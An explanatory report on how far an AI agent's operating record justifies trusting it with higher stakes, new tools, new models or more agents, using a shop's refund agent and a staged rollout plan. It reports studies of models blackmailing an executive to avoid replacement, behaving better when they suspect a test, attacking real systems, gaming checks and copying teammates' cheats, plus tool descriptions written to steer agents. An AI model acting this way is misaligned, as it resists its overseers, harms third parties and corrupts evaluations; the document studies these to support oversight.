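### Whether the agent treats the situation as real

Such tests are less useful if the agent behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's 2025 study examined this with a simulation in which the model handled email for a fictional company. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the replacement. In one version, which they ran 500 times, they told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real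 deployment.

Opus 4 wrote that the situation was real in 107 runs (21.4%) and blackmailed the executive in 59 of those (55.1%). It wrote that it was in an evaluation in 324 runs (64.8%) and blackmailed the executive in 21 of those (6.5%). Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in blackmail rates.

The cause is less clear. The researchers did not control which conclusion the model reached, and something else in a run could have made the model more likely both to call the situation real and to blackmail. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

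A small experiment on a newer model avoids the first problem by changing what the model reads. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a test environment with a tempting shortcut. In some runs, the prompt began with a sentence stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. That sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Claude Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative. The sentence was chosen because it had seemed the most telling in earlier tests, so an ordinary hint could have a smaller effect.

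The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

An AI agent that believes it is being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, a cybersecurity exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left the internet connection on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

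Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied simulated versions of the incident. The model often gave invalid justifications for believing that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

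An agent doing ordinary work could also mistake a real request for a test if the request is unusual, such as the first $50,000 refund request at a shop that has only ever made small refunds. The agent's good conduct on routine requests, which look real, may not carry over to that one.

### Why good conduct at low stakes may be weak evidence

AI safety researchers argue more generally that an agent may behave well because it has good aims, or because it has had no opportunity to gain much by behaving badly. As with the warranty claims, the log isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

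In the control version of the blackmail scenario in Anthropic's study, with no threat to the model and no conflict over goals, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. With both a threat and a conflict, Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of its runs. An owner who had seen only the control runs would have had a clean record to judge by. The scenario was highly artificial, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real deployments at the time, but it shows how much an agent's conduct can depend on a condition missing from its record.

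In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a setting as low-stakes if only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters, and that period is much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the system. Such settings are easier to handle because developers can let the system make mistakes and then correct it. Even a change in the mix of tasks does limited damage, because the system adapts before the losses become large.

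Christiano's aim for such a setting is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-aligned system, to within a constant multiple of

ρk√T

Here ρ is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If a refund costs at most $50 and retraining takes effect after 100 refunds, the agent can lose at most ρk, or $5,000, in that time. If a refund can cost up to $50,000, the maximum loss is $5 million.

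Dividing the formula by T gives an average loss per decision proportional to ρk/√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions therefore only halves the average. If ρ rises a thousandfold, the system needs a million times as many decisions to bring the average back down. Mathematicians have proved a guarantee of this kind for simpler learning problems. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but has no proof.

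The formula helps little when a single decision can do irreversible harm, because retraining comes too late. This is why Christiano treats catastrophes as a separate problem. Low-stakes decisions aren't necessarily safe either, since a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand.

Joe Carlsmith examines the extreme case in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). People sometimes say that humanity must get alignment right on the "first critical try", which Carlsmith ties to the first time an AI system, or a group of them, has enough power to take control from humanity if it tries. From then on, people depend on what the system chooses to do rather than on its inability to take control, and nobody could learn from a failure.

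Having just one chance to get something right is worrying only if there is a serious chance of failure. Carlsmith points out that a first sip from a bottle of water is a critical try if the water might contain a deadly poison, but the chance is so small that nobody worries. The argument is persuasive only if there is a serious chance that the system would misuse its power and safer trials can't reveal that it would.

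A refund agent is far from this extreme. If it fails on $50,000 refunds, the most likely causes are fraud, unfamiliar paperwork or a poor instruction, rather than a plan to wait for larger sums. But its owner has the same gap in the evidence, because an agent that has never been able to pay out $50,000 has no record of how it would use that power.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that small and large cases are continuous. Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get difficult things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by learning from lower-stakes work that is similar enough. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* collects related replies, including Sam Marks's argument that talk of a first critical try plays down what people can learn from non-critical tries. Another reply there is that deceptive behaviour may appear before AI systems are good enough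 at deception to hide it.

An agent waiting for a good opportunity to misuse its permissions would still have to recognise one correctly. Suppose it would act whenever it thought it could succeed, and it wrongly thought so in one small task in 1,000. If the failure check catches such attempts, the agent would have a 95% chance of being caught within 3,000 tasks. An agent that misjudged only one task in a million would almost certainly not be caught in that time. Carlsmith gives particular importance to the possibility that AI systems will actively work against attempts to learn their motives at low stakes, because continuity would then be least reliable in the cases where it mattered most.

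Experiments can partly show whether an agent's conduct changes smoothly as stakes rise. In Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles, Opus 5's discount grew by about ten percentage points while the stakes rose a millionfold, or less than two points for each tenfold rise. A change that gradual would be fairly safe to project one step ahead, unlike Grok 4.20's swings in the prisoner's dilemma.

The shop could take 20 old refund requests, change only the amounts and matching order details, and run its agent on each version at $50, $500, $5,000 and $50,000. An increase in wrong payments or needless refusals from one amount to the next would be a warning. Steady results up to $5,000 would be some reason to expect similar results at $10,000, but much weaker evidence about $50,000.

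Evidence from outside the operating history can distinguish agents whose logs are identical. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, covers how people use the model, as well as experience with earlier models, monitoring of its training, and abilities such as keeping secrets. An assessor would have reason to trust a clean record less if training had rewarded deception, and more if the model were very poor at hiding its intentions.

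Developers can also look for signs inside the model that it recognises a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's attempt to do this for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the internal evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing on whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that, an outsider who depends on what the supplier publishes, such as the shop, can't tell how far to discount the good results.

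The remaining reply is to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. AISI built a tool that simulates realistic deployments and used it to test whether Claude models would sabotage safety research. OpenAI's replays of real conversations, described earlier, serve the same purpose. The shop could likewise replay large refund requests that its staff have already decided, including the fraudulent ones.

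Nobody should give an agent a real chance to cause a disaster just to see what it does, so tests at very high stakes have to be simulations, and a capable agent may notice. A good result deserves less weight than a bad one because it may mean only that the agent recognised the test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. If the shop's agent pays a false $50,000 claim in a test environment, the owner shouldn't excuse the mistake because the agent wrote that the customer was probably fictional.

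## Judging a record after new tools or a new model

An agent can change while its customers and their requests stay the same. The owner may give it another tool, the supplier may replace the model, or the shop may add more agents. Suppose the first shop's agent has four tools, for order look-ups, address changes, refunds and cancellations, and the owner adds a fifth that issues store credit.

### What a new tool changes

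The credit tool gives the agent an action it has no record of using, and it also affects tasks the agent already handles. When a customer complains about a late parcel, the agent might now issue credit where it used to refund the postage.

A new tool also creates new combinations of calls. Going from four tools to five raises the number of possible two-call sequences from 16 to 25. A refund and a credit for the same complaint might each be right on its own, but an agent that gave both would compensate the customer twice.

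The worst possible outcome may also become worse. If the payment system rejects refunds larger than the original payment but nothing limits store credit, a misplaced decimal point in a credit could cost the shop thousands of dollars. The largest loss in the log would then no longer indicate how much the shop could lose.

Part of the record still applies. The log is still the best estimate of what customers ask for, at least until they learn that credit is available, and the code behind the four old tools hasn't changed. If the shop's software can recognise an order look-up and hide the credit tool while the agent handles it, the agent works on look-ups exactly as before, and those 1,500 successes still count in full. Telling the agent not to use the credit tool for look-ups is a weaker safeguard, because the agent still has the tool and may use it anyway.

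### New access and old behaviour

New access can make previously harmless behaviour harmful. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had acted against real systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models also ran without the safeguards included in released products. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs.

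Anthropic found that the models never departed from the exercise and that some tried to stop. The same actions would have harmed nobody in a closed simulation. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

Before granting new access, the shop can search its log for attempts that failed only because the agent lacked that access. Suppose the agent tried to change the price of an order nine times in 3,000 tasks, and the system refused every time. If the owner then allows price changes, the agent will probably make about three in every 1,000 tasks, whether or not anyone wants it to. A log with no such attempts is only mildly reassuring, because an agent may never try an action that isn't on its list of tools.

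### Tool descriptions and larger tool sets

Agents choose tools largely by reading their descriptions, so the wording of one description can affect how often an agent uses the others. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of tools that did the same thing. When the descriptions were also identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool on the list in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

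The researchers then balanced the order and added a sentence to one description in each pair, calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and urging its use whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, used that tool more than seven times as often as the other. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11.

GPT-4.1 still used at least one of the tools correctly in about 79% of cases, compared with 81% before the edit, because either tool could do the task. Refunds and store credit are not interchangeable, so a similar shift in tool choice at the shop would produce wrong outcomes. The effect of an edit can also depend on the model. A note that the tool "is maintained" led GPT-4.1 to prefer it by almost five to one but made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B. A description that works well with one model may therefore need retesting when the supplier replaces that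 model.

Studies of larger tool sets have had mixed results, partly because they add different kinds of tools. *ToolDreamer* (2025) added randomly chosen irrelevant tools to the right ones. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 each called tools about as well with larger sets as with ten tools, until they reached hard limits of 128 tools for GPT-4.1 and about 50 for Qwen3.

*ToolMATH* (2026) instead added tools that resembled the right ones. Accuracy fell, especially on problems that required many steps, even though the right tools were still available. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) found that enlarging a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 didn't consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it, which it attributes to similar tools crowding out the right one. These results suggest that adding a store-credit tool is riskier than adding a weather-forecast tool, because an agent is more likely to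 confuse it with the refund tool.

Comparing different tasks can exaggerate the effect of extra tools. In *OSWorld-MCP* (2025), a benchmark of computer tasks, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy was much lower on tasks with more available tools. But its accuracy also tended to be lower on those tasks when it used only the graphical interface, so they were probably harder to begin with.

Training a model to use its tools can even reverse the effect of adding more of them. *TimeART* (2026) tested questions about data recorded over time. Going from 5 tools to 21 lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 8B, which had not been trained to use them, from 43.5% to 40.3%, while a model trained to use them improved from 48.5% to 57%. If a shop rents a general-purpose model, its agent will probably be closer to the untrained one, at least for tools the shop built itself.

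Testing each tool separately isn't enough. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and found that competence at separate skills doesn't reliably lead to success on a whole task. It also cites a study in which models that lacked a required detail tended to invent a plausible value instead of asking for it. If the credit tool requires an expiry date and customers never mention one, the agent might make one up. The shop should test this case, as well as tasks in which both a refund and a credit are possible.

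### Rerunning logged tasks

The shop can measure the credit tool's effect on familiar work by rerunning logged tasks with the tool available. The test environment has to restore each order to its state at the time, so that an order the agent refunded in March is awaiting a refund again. The shop then compares the agent's tool calls, amounts and final decision with those in the log. If the agent acts differently on a share d of the tasks, its failure probability on the familiar mix can rise by at most d, because it handles the rest as it did before.

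Suppose the shop reruns all 3,000 tasks and the agent acts differently on 60 of them. If all 60 were wrong, the agent would now fail on 2% of tasks. Staff need to check only those 60 by hand. If they find no mistakes, the agent has completed all 3,000 tasks correctly with the new tool, and the 3/n rule again gives an upper bound of 0.001. If they find three mistakes, the bound is 0.0026.

This bound is valid only if the original log was right and nobody used the same tasks to improve the tool's description. Comparing tool calls also misses false statements in the agent's messages, so staff should read a sample of the messages.

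A recorded conversation is usable only until the agent asks a new question, because the recording has no answer to it. After that, a staff member or a simulated customer has to reply. The rerun also can't show how the agent handles requests that customers will make only once they know credit is available.

### The Princeton study of changed conditions

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) tested how well agents cope with smaller changes. They ran 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. One was the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions may require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other was τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

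Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also tested the agents under three kinds of change:

- They injected faults, such as time-outs and server errors, into tool calls with a probability of 20%.
- They altered tool interfaces, for example by renaming "reservation_id" to "reservationId" or changing 14:00 to 2:00 PM.
- They reworded each instruction in five ways, with typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing.

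An agent's score for each kind of change is its accuracy under that change divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. The table summarises the scores in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Change | Median score | Lowest score | Agents scoring at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected faults | 1.00 | 0.81 | 12 of 15 |
| Altered tool interfaces | 0.96 | 0.82 | 9 of 15 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2 of 15 |

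Most agents tolerated faults and format changes, but the models still differed in how well they handled reworded tasks. An agent with a score of 0.87 that normally completes 80% of its tasks completes about 70% when they are reworded. If the shop launches a phone app and customers start writing shorter, more careless messages, its agent could become less reliable even if nobody changes it.

The fault test may have been easier than it sounds. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. The chance that all three retries fail is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, so an agent would see errors on only about 2% of its calls. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of unreliable tools, reports less encouraging results. The most accurate model it tested scored 0.513, and accuracy declined as tasks required more tools.

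Rabanser and colleagues say the changes they tested are "only a subset" of the shifts agents face in practice. All three kinds of change preserved the meaning of the task, and none gave an agent new actions to take. So if an agent still works when fields are renamed, that is no evidence that it will choose correctly between a refund and store credit.

The study's overall reliability score averages robustness to these changes, consistency between runs, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of releases, this score rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. In the tracker, the agents' accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but their reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

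One part of the score measures how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on the same task:

(2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Agents also tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, so a shop that compares reruns with its log should ignore changes of order that don't affect the outcome.

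The study covers one agent design on each of two benchmarks, and other designs could give different results. Its customer-service findings are still relevant to the shop, because the most common rule violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

### Replacing the model

A new model can behave very differently from another model from the same company. The AI safety company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by gaming the check that scores their work. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using.

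According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. Even within one generation, Gemini 4 Hydrogen's rate of 18.6% was more than double Neon's. A shop that switched from Neon to 3.8 Flash to save money could not rely on Neon's record to predict how Flash would behave.

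Successive models can also behave very similarly. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. With 475 runs each, differences this small could be due to chance. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some cheating. The Decoder reports that AISI also concluded that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not just on how capable the model is. Customers can't see that training, so they can't tell from a model's name whether it will behave like the last one.

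These tests don't predict how often a model will get a refund wrong, so the shop needs results from its own tasks. It can run the new model on the 3,000 tasks in its log. It should also rerun the old model on a sample of them, because a failure may come from the test environment instead of the new model.

Suppose the old and new models attempt the same 300 tasks. The new model fails on five that the old one gets right, and the old one fails on none that the new one gets right. If the models were equally reliable, all five differences would go against the new one only one time in 32. Believing that the new model is no worse than the old one could justify counting some of the old record towards it, but this result would be strong evidence against that belief.

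A supplier may also update a model without changing its name. The shop can prevent this by specifying a dated version, if the supplier offers one. Tunctürk and colleagues didn't specify dated versions of GPT-5-mini or Gemini-2.5-Flash, so someone who repeats their chemicals study with the same model names may be testing different versions.

If the shop can't keep the agent on one version, it can rerun 20 randomly chosen tasks every day. If an update makes the agent fail on one task in 20, three days of reruns have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

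### Adding more agents

An agent with a good record working alone may behave differently in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, some of which had passed an automated check by cheating. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the cheat had succeeded, 94% of them cheated.

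Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt. The behaviour also carried over to new problems with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

If the shop's agents share notes, they could pick up each other's shortcuts, such as marking a complaint as resolved without answering it. A record from one agent working alone doesn't cover this risk. Removing rejected work from the shared notes is probably safer than leaving it there labeled as rejected.

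Another option is to have several models answer separately and take a majority vote, as Tunctürk and colleagues did in the chemicals study. Their ranges for the probability of failure were:

| System | Failure probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.0005–0.036 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 0.082–0.126 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 0.339–0.377 |
| Vote, calculated from the three models' results | 0.036–0.062 |
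| Vote, estimated from its own results | 0.012–0.050 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures and did much better than the weakest model, but it did not clearly beat the best one. This can happen when two weak models outvote a strong one. Suppose three models fail independently on 1%, 10% and 43% of tasks, and any two that fail give the same wrong answer. The majority is then wrong on 4.7% of tasks, so the shop would do better with the best model alone.

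The step that combines the answers can fail too. If it fails with probability V, and at least two models fail together with probability F, the whole system fails with probability

V + (1 − V)F

Adding models may reduce F, but it can't reduce V. When Tunctürk and colleagues set V to 5%, the lower end of the calculated range for the vote rose to 0.083, about the same as for Gemini-2.5-Flash alone.

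Only one vote failed in their tests. A server error had removed one model's answer, so the two remaining models had to agree, and one of them had left out a hazard statement. An owner who relies on voting should therefore test what happens when an agent is unavailable.

### Which changes restart the count

A workable rule is to restart the count for a task class whenever a change could affect the agent's decisions on those tasks or the consequences of those decisions, unless there is good evidence that the change makes no difference.

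| Change | What happens to the count |
|---|---|
| Repair to a tool's code that leaves the agent's information and options the same | Continues, after tests of the repaired tool |
| Renamed field or new date format | Continues if a rerun of logged tasks gives the same results |
| New tool, or new description of an old one | Restarts for every class in which the agent can see the tool |
| Higher limit or wider permission | Restarts for every class in which the agent could use it |
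| Edited instructions | Restarts for every class that uses them |
| New or retrained model | Restarts for every class |
| Another agent that votes or shares notes | Restarts for the system as a whole |

After restarting the count, the shop can still use the old log to see what customers ask for and to find realistic test tasks. Reruns like those for the credit tool can rebuild much of the count before the changed agent handles any customers. The shop should keep reruns and live tasks in separate columns, because a test environment may leave out something that matters in use.

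Rabanser and colleagues warn that even minor prompt changes can alter an agent's behaviour, which supports the seemingly harsh line for edited instructions. They recommend automatic tests after each update, with an alert if reliability changes significantly. Tunctürk and colleagues suggest repeating the assessment whenever the model, the prompt or the mix of tasks changes, and allowing release only if the result is good.

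Frequent changes to an agent limit how low a failure rate its live record can support. A shop that handles 1,000 tasks a month and edits its instructions every month never has more than 1,000 tasks with one version, so its upper bound on the failure rate can't fall below 0.003. If it saved the edits for a quarterly release, it would have 3,000 tasks with each version, and the bound could fall to 0.001. Changes to the agent's tone of voice can wait for the quarterly release, but repairs to serious faults shouldn't.

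## Widening an agent's scope in stages

The shop can't tell from its record how well its agent would handle large refunds regularly, and it can't get that evidence without letting the agent handle some. The usual solution is to widen the scope in stages. The owner limits what the agent can do in the new conditions, collects results there and recalculates the bound, then either widens the scope further or withdraws the new permission. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) describes this as common practice for self-driving cars, where companies deploy a new type of vehicle on a small scale and expand gradually if there are no surprises.

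### Confidence bootstrapping

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how large each stage can be. They call the process confidence bootstrapping because a little initial confidence justifies a short period of use, and safe use during that period then justifies a longer one.

The assessor starts with a degree of confidence, P, that the system has no faults that could cause a mishap, such as an accident. This confidence has to come from the system's design and testing. Suppose the system then completes some tasks without a mishap, and the owner wants the next stage to be k times as long. The worst-case chance of getting through it without a mishap is the lowest value of

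(P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (P + (1 − P)x)

for any x between 0 and 1. Here x is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the record so far. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the lowest value is 0.94, when x is about 0.69. The most dangerous kind of faulty system is therefore one that had a 69% chance of passing the first stage but has an 84% chance of failing in the second.

The table shows how much initial confidence the assessor needs.

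| Length of next stage, relative to the record | For a 90% chance of no mishap | For 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The same | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 3 times | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 10 times | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 100 times | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

In the last row, the initial confidence is almost as high as the final, so the record adds very little. A short record can support a moderate next step but not a huge one.

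In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an assessor is 80% confident that a self-driving car has no more than one accident in 10⁸ km, and wants a 90% chance of no accidents in each stage. At 10,000 km a month, an accident rate that low adds at most one percentage point of risk over the first 100 vehicle-months, so Bishop and colleagues treat the rate as zero. Their table then allows each stage to be three times as long as the accident-free record so far. A company could run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If those 13 vehicle-months pass without an accident, the next stage can last 39 vehicle-months, or about 4.3 months with nine cars.

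The 90% doesn't apply to the first month, because there is no record yet. In the worst case, the first car has a 20% chance of an accident that month. Starting with one car limits the number of accidents, but it doesn't make that car safer. Other road users also share the risk without agreeing to it, so the initial 80% needs good evidence.

Rapid growth uses up the permitted amount of operation sooner. In another example, five vehicles work in a controlled environment, such as a mine, for two years. Their record supports another 600 vehicle-months at 95% confidence, which would last the five vehicles ten years. If the manufacturer starts adding ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months will last only about ten months. If it adds three a month for the first year instead, they will last more than 15 months.

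An AI agent's workload can grow much faster than a fleet of cars because nobody has to build anything. A shop could increase the number of large refunds its agent handles from 100 a month to 10,000 a month overnight, so it should limit each stage by the number of tasks rather than by time.

### A staged plan for large refunds

Suppose the shop handles 1,000 tasks a month, large refunds will make up 10.2% of them, and a wrong one costs $2,000. The shop could use three stages:

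| Stage | What the agent may do | What staff check | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Propose large refunds | Every proposal, before payment | 300 proposals without a failure |
| 2 | Pay half of the large refunds, chosen at random | Every payment, afterwards | 100 payments without a failure |
| 3 | Pay all large refunds up to $2,000 | A random fifth of payments | None, as the checks continue |

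In stage 1 the agent proposes a refund and a person approves, changes or rejects it. The shop scores the agent's original proposal, so a mistake that the reviewer corrects still counts as a failure. This stage takes about three months. The shop needs 300 proposals, in addition to the six large refunds in the log, to restore the original bound of 0.001 for the new mix.

Staff would have to decide these refunds anyway, so they can decide each one before they see the agent's proposal. That way, a plausible proposal can't influence them. A second person can settle any disagreement.

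The shop also needs a written rule for what counts as a correct refund, because an intervention can hide what would have happened without it. Salako and Muhammad discuss this problem for a monitor that makes a car brake. A safe outcome after the car brakes doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an assessor has to use data logged beforehand to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Similarly, if a reviewer rejects a refund and the customer never replies, the shop can't tell from the silence whether the claim was false. It should save the order, the messages and the policy as they stood when the agent made its proposal, along with the version of the agent.

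The 300 proposals have to come from all large-refund requests or a random sample of them. If staff keep the difficult cases for themselves, the agent will be given permission based on its record with easy ones.

After stage 1 the agent has handled 306 large refunds without a failure, which supports an upper bound of about 0.01 on its failure probability for that class. The 100 payments in stage 2 therefore have an expected loss of at most about $2,000. With a uniform prior, the chance that the agent gets all 100 right is 75%. An owner who wanted a 90% chance could allow only 34 payments before recalculating.

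An owner who was already 80% sure that the agent almost never gets a large refund wrong could use the bootstrapping table instead and allow 918. The record is the same in both cases, so the difference between 34 and 918 comes from the prior. For an agent built on a language model, 34 is much easier to defend.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A wrong proposal in stage 1 does little harm, because the reviewer corrects it, but the owner needs to decide in advance what happens next. If the shop leaves the agent unchanged, it can keep counting and accept one failure in 474 proposals, which supports the same bound of 0.01 as 300 without a failure. This second chance makes the test slightly easier to pass. An agent that gets one large refund in 100 wrong would pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

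If the shop changes the agent to fix the mistake, the count goes back to zero. Each restart also gives the agent another chance to pass by luck. An agent that fails on one proposal in 100, and is not improved by the fixes, has a 22% chance of passing within five attempts. With unlimited attempts, it will eventually pass. The owner should set the number of attempts before starting. If the owner allows two attempts, requiring about 370 failure-free proposals in each keeps the overall chance of passing such an agent at 5%.

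The test also rejects some good agents. An agent that gets one large refund in 1,000 wrong has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300 proposals, so a single failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove the agent is bad.

An early accident is strong evidence that a self-driving car misses its safety target. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a car that should have less than one serious accident in 10⁸ km but has one within the first 10⁵ km. A car that only just met the target would have about a 0.1% chance of this. In their method, one accident removes all confidence, which they consider reasonable early on. The method becomes unsuitable later, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident. Zhao and colleagues' version of conservative Bayesian inference can take a few failures into account.

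Once the agent can pay without approval, the shop needs rules for withdrawing that permission:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong person, or an attempt to get around a limit | Stop all payments by the agent immediately |
| One wrong large refund in stage 2 | Return to stage 1 and restart the count |
| One wrong large refund in the stage 3 audits | Return to stage 1 and audit the unchecked payments |
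| New model, tool or instructions that affect refunds | Return to stage 1 |

The stage 3 audits cover about 20 large refunds a month. If the agent started getting one in 20 wrong, three months of audits would have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake. Over those three months, the agent would have made about 15 wrong payments, worth $30,000. A shop that can't afford this should audit more than a fifth of its large refunds. An agent that gets only one in 1,000 wrong would trigger the same rule in about 6% of three-month periods, so false alarms should be rare enough to tolerate.

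### Watching for changes in the tasks

The results of each stage apply only while the tasks stay similar. Bishop and colleagues warn against using a summer trial to predict performance in winter, and note that one test vehicle can't cover all the regions where a future fleet will drive. The shop's three-month trial, for example, could miss the returns that follow Christmas or a sale of expensive goods.

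The simplest check is to count each class of task every month. The shop expects 102 large refunds per 1,000 tasks, and the count would rarely exceed 130 by chance alone. If large refunds rose to 15% of tasks, the upper bound on the overall failure probability would go from 0.001 to about 0.0015. The increase is small because the shop now has a record of 306 successful large refunds.

New kinds of large refund are more serious, because the agent's earlier successes may not show how well it will handle them. Signs of a new kind include unfamiliar payment methods or attachments, a cluster of requests just below the $2,000 limit, and several customers using the same wording, which may be copied fraud. The shop should also keep tracking the agent's steps, retries and hand-overs, and the time reviewers spend on each case.

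The shop can require approval again for only the affected tasks. For instance, if refunds in a new currency appear, a person can approve those while the agent continues to pay the others.

### Twin-engine aircraft on long routes

Aviation regulators have used a staged approach for decades. US rules once generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine speed. In 1985 the FAA began to allow flights up to 120 minutes away under ETOPS (extended-range twin-engine operations), and in 1988 it extended the limit to 180 minutes.

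Under the 1988 guidance, an airline normally needed about a year's experience with a particular combination of aircraft and engine before it could fly 120-minute routes. It then needed about a year on those routes before it could move to 180 minutes. The worldwide fleet also needed a good record, normally based on at least 250,000 engine-hours:

| Maximum distance from an airport | Highest acceptable rate of engine shutdowns in flight | Shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours at that rate |
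|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | About 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours | 12.5 |
| 180 minutes | About 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours | 5 |

The stricter rate more than makes up for the longer flight to an airport. If engines fail independently, the chance that the second engine also fails on the way is about one in 10,000 for a two-hour flight at the first rate, and about one in 17,000 for a three-hour flight at the stricter one.

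Regulators could measure these rates because engine shutdowns are common enough to count and an aircraft can normally land safely after one engine shuts down. Crashes caused by the loss of both engines are far too rare to measure this way. A fleet with a true rate of 0.05 would have only about a 1.5% chance of recording five or fewer shutdowns in 250,000 hours. The shop's corrected proposals similarly reveal the agent's mistakes before they cost money.

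The FAA approved the Boeing 777 for 180-minute routes without this history, on 30 May 1995, about a week before its first passenger flight. Boeing had designed the aircraft to avoid problems that had affected earlier twins, and had tested it extensively, including 1,000 flights that simulated airline service. Those flights alone could not have established the shutdown rate. Even at five hours each, they would have given the two engines 10,000 hours combined, while the 3/n rule requires 150,000 hours without a shutdown to support a rate of 0.02 per 1,000 hours. The FAA therefore relied heavily on engineering evidence. European regulators initially allowed only 120 minutes and wanted a year of experience before going further.

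An agent's owner can also shorten a stage based on other evidence, such as tests on old requests or a payment system that blocks certain mistakes. But engineers understand what causes an engine failure much better than what causes a particular mistake by a language model, so an owner has less reason to skip the early stages than the FAA had.

### How users and developers extend trust

People often give agents more freedom without a formal plan. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, users approve each action, but they can turn on full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions.

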